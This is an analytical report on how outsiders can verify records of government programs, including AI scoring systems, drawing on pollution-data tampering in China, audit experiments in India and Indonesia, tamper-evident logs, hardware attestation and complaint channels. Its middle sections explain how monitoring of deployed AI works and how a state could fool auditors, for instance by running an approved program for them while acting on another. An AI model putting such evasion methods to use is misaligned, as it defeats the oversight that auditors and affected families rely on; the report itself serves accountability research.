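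Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 Chinese cities just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. Automating the monitors would not make the air worse, so the jump suggests that the earlier readings were too low.

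The 2020 working paper on the same data addresses the obvious alternative explanations for the jump. The instruments for PM10 stayed the same, and neither satellite measurements nor the monitors at US consulates in five of the cities showed a jump. Cities were allowed to switch early, perhaps in a clean season that would hide the change, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the deadline.

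The false reporting matched the officials' incentives. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the index, rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. An office that has to keep its rate of upheld appeals low would probably distort the appeal figures first. An outside monitor should therefore also collect numbers that don't affect anyone's promotion, such as calls to the helpline.

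A benefits office could copy the Chinese monitoring network by sending each decision to an outside body as the program makes it, instead of sending a summary at the end of the month. Staff then could not choose which cases to count after seeing the month's results. China's readings became more accurate without a free press or independent courts, which is encouraging for other places where the press, courts and auditors are weak. But China's central government wanted accurate information about its local officials and had the power to get it, while a national ministry that monitors itself has no superior to demand accurate records.

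### Cotton in the sensors

The air-monitoring network protected readings only after the instruments had produced them, which left the air samples open to tampering. In February 2016 a monitoring station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an moved to a university roof, and Li Sen, the head of the district's monitoring unit, used the move to get a key and memorise the password. He and his staff then stuffed cotton into the sampling machines. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) counts 28 such episodes in February and early March. Li told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered him "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

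Two of the staff deleted surveillance footage, according to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. By then the network had published the false readings live, and the environment ministry used them in its ranking of 74 cities.

Comparison with neighbouring stations exposed the officials' tampering. On the evening of 5 March, PM10 at the Chang'an station fell from 361 to 213 in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. Staff at the national monitoring centre noticed the low figures in a routine audit. Officials in another Xi'an district had also used cotton to tamper with a monitoring site, and other sites in that district recorded levels more than four times as high. Seven people from the two districts went to prison for 15 to 22 months.

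In a benefits office, a record can be false from the moment it is entered. A clerk can mark an appeal as withdrawn when the family never withdrew it. HMRC, without intending to deceive, counted families who did not answer its letters as having left the country. Even if software stores and transmits such entries perfectly, the error rate calculated from them will be too low.

Comparing neighbouring districts can work here too. If 12% of appeals succeed in most districts and 2% succeed in one, that district is either unusually careful or misrecording its appeals, and an auditor has a reason to visit. The comparison fails if the ministry tells every district to record appeals in the same misleading way. The auditor then needs a source outside the ministry, like the satellites in China. A phone survey of the families would be enough.

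### Auditors the factories did not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

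Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and applied new rules to a randomly chosen half for two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
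- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old rules, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from their boilers. The colleges measured the same plants and found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. This improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it was assigned to under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

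Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but its timing was not random. The regulator was also unusually cooperative. It approved the experiment and had staff on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. It also punished offenders, and had cut off water or power at about 10% of these plants in the year before the study.

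A provider that hires an auditor to examine its own scoring program is in the same position as the Gujarat factories. A regulator could instead charge every deployer a fee, assign auditors by lottery and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. The fee has to be high enough for auditors to check whether the people the program flagged were really ineligible, which is the expensive part of an AI audit. An auditor on a low fee will probably only read the provider's documents. In a small country, there may be only two or three qualified firms, all hoping for other work from the same ministry. In that case, a foreign university could do the re-checks.

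### How a tamper-evident log works

Even honest auditors need records that nobody has altered before they arrive. A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes or deletions. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one.

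Each time the program makes a decision, the logging software writes an entry with the case, the result and the fingerprint of the previous entry. It then calculates a fingerprint of the whole entry to include in the next one. Here is a log with three invented entries and shortened fingerprints.

| Entry | Decision | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case 4471, score 83, payment stopped | none | 7f3a |
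| 2 | Case 4472, score 12, no action | 7f3a | c21b |
| 3 | Case 4473, score 91, payment stopped | c21b | 58e0 |

Every night the office sends the latest fingerprint, 58e0, to several outsiders, such as the national auditor and a university abroad. Suppose an official later changes entry 1 to "no action". Its fingerprint changes to, say, 90d4 and no longer matches the 7f3a stored in entry 2. The official can recalculate entries 2 and 3 to hide the mismatch, but the latest fingerprint will then differ from the 58e0 the outsiders hold.

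The log depends on those outside copies because if the office held the only copy of the latest fingerprint, it could rewrite the whole chain and nobody could tell. Even with them, the office can rewrite anything it has recorded since the last deposit, so nightly deposits are much safer than monthly ones. The outsiders should compare what they received, in case the office sent them different versions.

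A deposited fingerprint of a log contains no names or scores, so an office can send it abroad without sending anyone's file. But it is useful only if an auditor eventually sees the log itself. A ministry can refuse to hand the log over or say it was destroyed, and nobody can recover the entries from the fingerprint. The technique is old and cheap, but *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, found no log format in broad use. It describes one framework that uses such fingerprints to record every update to a language model, which would let an auditor see whether somebody had retrained a model after the first complaints.

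An auditor cannot use a tamper-evident log to find entries that were false from the start. Such a log at the Xi'an station would have preserved the readings taken through cotton, and one for Robodebt would have accurately recorded the unlawful debts.

The chain also doesn't reveal decisions that nobody entered. To find those, an auditor has to compare the log with a record somebody else keeps. If the treasury stopped 10,400 payments in a month and the log contains 10,000, 400 are missing. The office could also print each entry's fingerprint on the letter to the family, so that an advice centre can check whether the case is in the log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) recommends a type of log that makes such checks easy. This log combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. In a log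 of a million entries, the advice centre would need only about 20 fingerprints to confirm that one case is included.

### Re-checking a random sample

The way to find false entries is to investigate some cases again, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If inspectors re-check a randomly chosen share f of all records, and k records are false, the chance that they pick at least one false record is:

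chance = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 5% of records re-checked and 50 false ones, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

| False records | 1% re-checked | 5% re-checked | 20% re-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An official who falsifies a few records each month has a fair chance of escaping one round of checks but is unlikely to escape a year of them. If five records a month are false and 5% of all records are re-checked, the chance of re-checking at least one false record is 23% in the first month and 95% over a year.

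An inspector who picks a false record still has to recognise it as false. If inspectors recognise only half of the false records they examine, the 92% falls to 72%. Rereading the same file will miss most of them. Detecting them requires phoning the family, looking at the original documents or visiting.

Honest errors make falsified records harder to detect. Suppose an office has 10,000 records, of which 200 contain honest errors and 50 were falsified. Inspectors who re-check 500 will find about ten honest errors and two or three falsified records. No single error proves intent, but the direction of the errors may, because honest errors should go both ways and nearly all falsified records favour the office. In Gujarat, auditors under the old rules reported 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the particle limit, but the colleges found only 19% there.

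The office should deposit the log's latest fingerprint before the inspectors draw their sample, and the inspectors should draw it using numbers that the office could not have predicted. Staff who know in advance which cases will be chosen can take care over those and neglect the rest. If they learn the selection while they can still edit the records, they can fix the chosen ones before the inspectors see them.

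### Proving which program ran

An office might show auditors one version of a program and use another on the public. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing the program's behaviour cannot rule this out, because good answers in a test do not show that everybody else gets the same model. Hardware attestation addresses this problem with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a computer chip. When a program starts in a protected part of the chip, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

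Bicakci's design applies this to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. For each proposal, the protected software signs a record that links the original file, the model, the scoring rules, the result and the time. An appeal board could check that the agency used the approved model on the file the applicant sent, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. The agency could still keep the model and the rules secret from applicants.

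A similar record might have caught the unplanned five-year search in the British child benefit case. If the search period had been part of the approved configuration, the first batch would have failed the comparison. The same check would have passed every Robodebt debt, because the approved calculation was itself wrong. Bicakci states this limit and warns of a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved versions. An audit office or a foreign standards body would be a better choice to maintain it.

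In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs an auditor's tests on a model inside protected hardware and publishes a signed result. The provider does not have to show the auditor the model, and the auditor does not have to show the provider the test questions. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

The prototype ran three standard tests on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of using the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected graphics chips could reduce the multiple to about five. Cost should be a smaller obstacle for most benefits programs, which do far less calculation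 per case than a language model.

Protected graphics chips are now in use. An outsider can verify that a chip is a genuine Nvidia model running in its protected mode, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described the method as better suited to checks on a single chip than to large models spread over many chips. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (November 2026) describes a system that starts a model only if its files match the expected fingerprints and the graphics chip passes its check. Users do not check the chip themselves, so they have to trust the service that does.

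All of these systems also rely on the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on protected hardware, and Bicakci thinks a state with detailed knowledge of a chip might be able to forge its signatures. Running the same audit on chips from two manufacturers would make forgery harder, but a flaw in either chip could then expose the secret model or test questions.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular result, and anyone can check it without seeing the model or trusting the hardware, but it requires far more computation. According to *FairZK* (2025), which describes a system for proving that a model is fair, earlier researchers needed 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One earlier method would have taken an estimated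 four days to prove the fairness of a network with 62,000 parameters, and another took several minutes for a network with 130. Kenya's health contribution test, which uses 43 variables, is much closer in size to the smallest of these, so proofs may become practical for simple welfare formulas long before they are practical for chatbots. "Fair" in such a proof means whatever definition the prover chose, and the proof does not check whether the data on each family are correct.

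Few of these methods are sold commercially. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer customers and found that none of the four sold zero-knowledge proofs, a certificate for each answer or cryptographically signed test results. Ansari also rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling deployed AI systems, including attestation, against different opponents, and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

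Such a state can run the approved program for the auditors and stop payments based on the output of a second program running elsewhere, without breaking the chip. Requiring a signed record for every stopped payment would make this harder to hide, because the families' letters would lack a valid signature. Somebody outside the ministry would still have to collect and check those letters.

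## Whether governments act on what monitoring finds

Accurate records lead to correction only if someone who reads them has both a reason and the power to fix the failure. A ministry can know that its program wrongly stops people's payments without the country's ruler knowing, and the ruler can know without the public finding out.

Officials in Kenya and Britain learned of errors early and carried on. Kenya's health authority launched its income formula despite IDinsight's warning, and HMRC expanded its checks despite the wrongful suspensions in the pilot. In Telangana, by contrast, officers delivered more cheques to farmers because they expected their superiors to see the phone-survey ratings. The ratings did not need press coverage to have this effect.

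Officials are most likely to correct a failure quietly if the repair is cheap, they won't be blamed and a superior wants it done. Delay makes each of these conditions harder to meet. Suppose a formula wrongly withholds $40 a month from 5,000 pensioners. The ministry owes them $200,000 after one month and $7.2 million after three years, by which time somebody also has to explain the delay. A ministry therefore has much more reason to hide an old error than a new one.

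### Why some rulers tolerate critical news

Two theories of media control in authoritarian states help explain which failures a ruler wants to hear about. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) begins with a ruler who depends on officials but cannot easily tell which of them do their jobs badly. Inspectors or secret police could report on them, but *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) points out that officials have reasons to collude with whoever monitors them. Free media give the ruler another source of evidence for rewarding good officials and punishing bad ones, but they also let citizens read about the ruler's own failures.

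Rulers with oil revenue gain less from free media and are less likely to allow them. A ruler who depends on a productive economy loses money when officials are incompetent, whereas oil revenue keeps coming in under a mediocre administration. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tested this with data on many countries over time and found that media were less free in oil-rich economies, especially in non-democracies, even after controlling for each country's fixed characteristics. The main objection is that oil money also pays for police and for newspapers' loyalty, which would produce the same correlation even if rulers never thought about their officials' competence.

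The formal model in *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) adds the risk of an uprising. In it, investigative reports keep lower-level officials in check, but they can also reveal how widespread discontent is. A man who has lost his land may stay at home if he thinks he is the only one, but join a protest after reading about 10,000 others. The regime therefore permits some reporting on local officials and cuts it back when social tension is high. In an extension of the model, the regime may restrict newspapers further if more information reaches people by routes it cannot control, such as the internet, so outside monitoring could lead to tighter press controls.

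Studies of Chinese censorship fit parts of this account. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) bases the conclusion in its title on posts collected from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them. *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) argues that censors treat complaints about the government's performance differently from challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. *China's Media Censorship* (Tai, 2014) examined 1,403 secret censorship directives and found that over time the propaganda authorities banned fewer reports but guided more.

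None of these results directly tests the claim that censorship tightens as tension rises. To test it, a researcher would need a measure of discontent that censorship has not distorted. Without one, someone could explain any new restriction afterwards as a response to hidden anger.

### Which AI failures a government would want found

Neither theory is about AI, but each has implications for it. The table applies them to four failures.

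| Failure | If the ruler needs competent officials | If the ruler fears unrest |
|---|---|---|
| A district office falsely marks appeals as withdrawn | Wants to know | May let newspapers report it in calm times |
| A national formula overcharges millions of poor households | Wants to know if it harms revenue or the economy | Wants to know, but keeps it out of the news |
| The same formula undercharges the rich | Wants to know, unless oil pays the bills | Keeps it quiet if the poor would resent it |
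| Police software flags the wrong people as dissidents | Wants to know, because it wastes officers' time | Keeps the software itself secret |

The Kenyan formula fits the third row, because the government accepted overcharging poor households in order to assess rich ones correctly.

Unlike a newspaper, monitoring can inform the ruler without informing anybody else. That makes it more acceptable to a nervous government, but it may also weaken a ruler's reason to allow a free press. In the first theory, rulers put up with reporters because they have no better way to learn about their officials, and reliable private monitoring would give them one. A foreign donor who pays for such a system could therefore help the families it finds but, over time, harm the reporters who might have found others. This is a deduction from the model, and the effect could be small.

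### How Chinese officials handle complaints

China's complaint channels are a partial test of whether governments act on reported failures, because residents can use them to alert officials without going to the press. Most large cities run a 12345 hotline for problems with public services. Beijing's hotline handled 24.195 million reports in 2024, with a resolution rate of 96.7%, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

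Researchers who read officials' replies on similar channels found far fewer solved problems. *How institutionalized feedback works* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined 238,835 messages posted to city Party secretaries on a national website in 2020 and 2021. Officials answered 97.6% of them. Of the answers, 70.8% were concrete and 46.1% contained some action, but the researchers classed only 15.0% as resolving the problem. The other 85% were not all failures, since many people had only asked a question or made a suggestion, and some repairs may have followed later.

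Official and independent figures differ partly because they use different definitions. In *Mechanical Responsiveness*, Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025) examined 861 online petitions in one district of a very large city. The district completed 91% of its cases each year, but resolved only 32.4% of the environmental complaints. A local official said that completing a case usually means telling the petitioner the outcome. When residents asked the government to remove chemical plants that gave off toxic gas, it replied with advice on renovating village houses.

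Democracies also leave many complaints unresolved. In Mumbai, officials addressed 44% of roughly 20,000 complaints about the water supply between 2016 and 2018, as Kumar (2025) reports in *How the content of digital complaints shapes bureaucratic responsiveness in Mumbai*.

Pressure affects who gets an answer. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) describe an experiment in which they sent online requests to 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third replied to an ordinary request, and counties were more responsive if the request threatened collective action or a report to higher authorities. *Online Political Participation in China* says the cost of a solution also matters. One of Hu and colleagues' cases involves both pressure and cost. In June 2023, more than 30 migrant workers complained about unpaid wages, and officials discovered that the employer owed money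 to over 130. The officials classed the matter as a serious collective conflict, ordered the employer to pay, and had an agreement by early July.

A wrong risk score seldom creates such pressure, because the affected families live in different places and do not know one another. Correcting the score may also mean rebuilding the program. On this evidence, most of these families should expect a prompt, polite reply but no change.

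Officials also decide which complaints other people see. The district that Hu and colleagues studied did not publish petitions that were sensitive, personal or closely related to collective action, so disputes over relocation or unfinished housing rarely appeared online. Anyone who measured the government's performance from the published cases would miss some of the worst disputes.

Pan and Chen found a different kind of suppression in leaked emails from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, a level of government below the province. The emails included 643 internal reports on 3,423 online complaints from 2012 to 2014. Some reports went to the province and others stayed in the prefecture. Complaints that accused the prefecture's own government of wrongdoing were less likely to reach the province than complaints about matters like schools or pollution. Accusations against county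 officials also tended to stay in the prefecture if the officials had workplace or birthplace ties to its leaders, and were more likely to reach the province if the officials had no such ties.

Most of these complaints stayed up on websites the prefecture could not censor, so the public could read accusations that were missing from the reports to the province. Lorentzen's account assumes that information about local officials reaches the centre once the regime permits it, but in this prefecture the officials in between filtered it. The leak covers only one prefecture, but any ministry that compiles its own error reports for the cabinet has the same opportunity to filter them.

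### Audits and villagers in Indonesia

If a government cannot rely on complaints reaching the top, it can send auditors or ask residents to monitor projects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared the two approaches in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that the central audit agency would certainly audit their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. In other randomly chosen villages, residents received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials had to account for the money. In a third group, the invitations came with anonymous comment forms.

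To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. They checked prices with local suppliers and asked villagers what wages they had received. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent and found that, on average, about 24% of the spending was missing.

The promise of an audit reduced the missing share of spending from roughly 28% to just under 20%. The remaining losses may have persisted because most of the auditors' findings concerned procedures and would not have proved a crime. Some corruption also changed form, as project officials gave more of the jobs to their relatives.

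The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the forms produced hundreds of comments in each village, but neither had a statistically significant effect on total missing spending. Invitations substantially reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but did not reduce missing materials, which made up about three quarters of the cost. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out. Where the village government was involved, local leaders could steer the forms to their supporters.

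Families are in a similar position with an AI system. They can check their own payment, as the workers checked their wages, but they cannot inspect the formula, and each has little reason to spend weeks on a fault that affects everybody. Community monitors are therefore probably most useful for collecting facts about individual payments, which an auditor with access to the program can then combine. A school, a clinic or a religious charity would be a safer place to report those facts than the benefits office.

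The audits worked partly because the findings were public. Auditors read them aloud at an open village meeting, where shame in front of neighbours was a more realistic threat than prosecution. As with the Brazilian audits, the result does not show what effect the audits would have if only a minister saw the reports.

### When monitoring exposes the people who complain

A government can use a list of people who dispute its decisions to find its critics as well as its errors. In the district that Hu and colleagues studied, petitioners had to give up anonymity to improve their chance of success. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese city whose hotline has a special taskforce for "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest. In another city, operators recorded callers' moods and classed 541 callers as "out of control", according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens’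 Emotions*. A supervisor there cited the large number of "mild" callers as evidence that people liked the service. The police could use the same records to look for troublemakers.

Monitoring can also make surveillance more effective. An outsider who tells the police that their face recognition system confuses two men protects the innocent one but also helps the police find the other, who may be a dissident. With systems like the one in Xinjiang, even a correct flag harms people who have done nothing wrong, so outsiders should publish the criteria for flagging people but not disclose technical faults.

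Where the system has a legitimate purpose, three design choices reduce the danger to complainants. Each makes some failures harder to detect.

| Design | How it protects people | What it costs in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal data: record only the district, week, decision and outcome | A leaked file names nobody | Nobody can call a family back to check, and errors that hit one ethnic group are invisible |
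| Aggregate publication: release only counts above a minimum | Officials cannot guess who complained in a village | Small clusters appear late or never |
| Storage outside the deployer | The ministry cannot search complaints for critics | Matching a complaint to its case file takes the ministry's cooperation |

Suppose 40 districts each wrongly stopped payments to six families a month, and an auditor published only counts of ten or more. The monthly table would be blank, although 240 families had lost their money. A quarterly table would show 18 families in every district, but the first of them would have waited three months. The auditor could instead publish the national total every month, which would show how many families were affected but not where. However, if a table shows the total and the count for every district but one, anyone can find the missing count by subtraction.

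Removing names and telephone numbers from complaints creates a different difficulty, because investigators can no longer ask families for the documents that would prove their entitlement. A random case number, known only to the family, is a reasonable compromise. The family can use it to add evidence or look up the result, but the investigator still cannot reach families who never come back.

Records kept abroad are out of the ministry's reach, but hackers or another government may want them. The holder can encrypt the records and split the key between two institutions so that neither can read them alone. But if one institution closes or refuses to cooperate, nobody can use the evidence.

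### Who outside the country could act

If neither the ministry nor the ruler will act and publication is dangerous, a monitor can take the findings to recipients abroad, whose powers differ greatly.

| Recipient | What it can compel | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A lender that finances the system | Reports, audits or changes that the loan agreement requires | Impose much once it has paid out the money |
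| A regulator in the provider's home country | Documents and corrections from the provider | Give orders to a foreign ministry |
| A regional human rights court | A binding judgment against the state, often with compensation | Enforce the judgment itself |
| A professional body | Answers from its own members, on pain of expulsion | Compel a ministry or a non-member |

Of the four, a lender can probably act fastest if it wants to. The Indonesian road programme, financed by a World Bank loan, paid villages in instalments of 40%, 40% and 20%, and each village had to account for the money before receiving the next instalment. A lender could likewise require an independent test of a benefits formula before each payment to the ministry. Its staff may hesitate, because a bad result would also make the project they approved look bad. People harmed by a World Bank project can complain to the Bank's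 Inspection Panel, but the Panel examines whether the Bank followed its own policies and cannot give orders to the borrower.

A regulator that oversees the provider is most useful when the fault lies in the product. Once the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, European authorities will be able to demand documents from a provider and order a dangerous system off the European market. If the provider sells the same program in Europe and Africa, a correction made for European customers may also reach African families. Oversight of the provider will not help if the ministry caused the problem by entering bad data or setting a harsh threshold, or if the ministry wrote the program itself.

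Whether people can turn to a regional court depends on where they live. A Serbian family that loses its benefit because of the Social Card can go to the European Court of Human Rights, though normally only after trying the national courts, which can take years. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, accepts human rights cases without that step, but Mali left the bloc in January 2025. Asia has no regional human rights court, so families in Telangana and depositors in Henan don't have this option.

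Professional bodies have the least power over governments, but they can influence individuals. An auditor or doctor who may lose a licence for signing a false report has a reason to refuse. Software engineers in most countries don't need a licence, so the threat of losing one matters much less to them.

Any of these recipients would probably ask the ministry for its side before acting. If they forward the original complaints, the ministry learns who complained. They can withhold the families' names and send counts and invented test cases instead, but the ministry may then reply that it cannot investigate cases it cannot identify.
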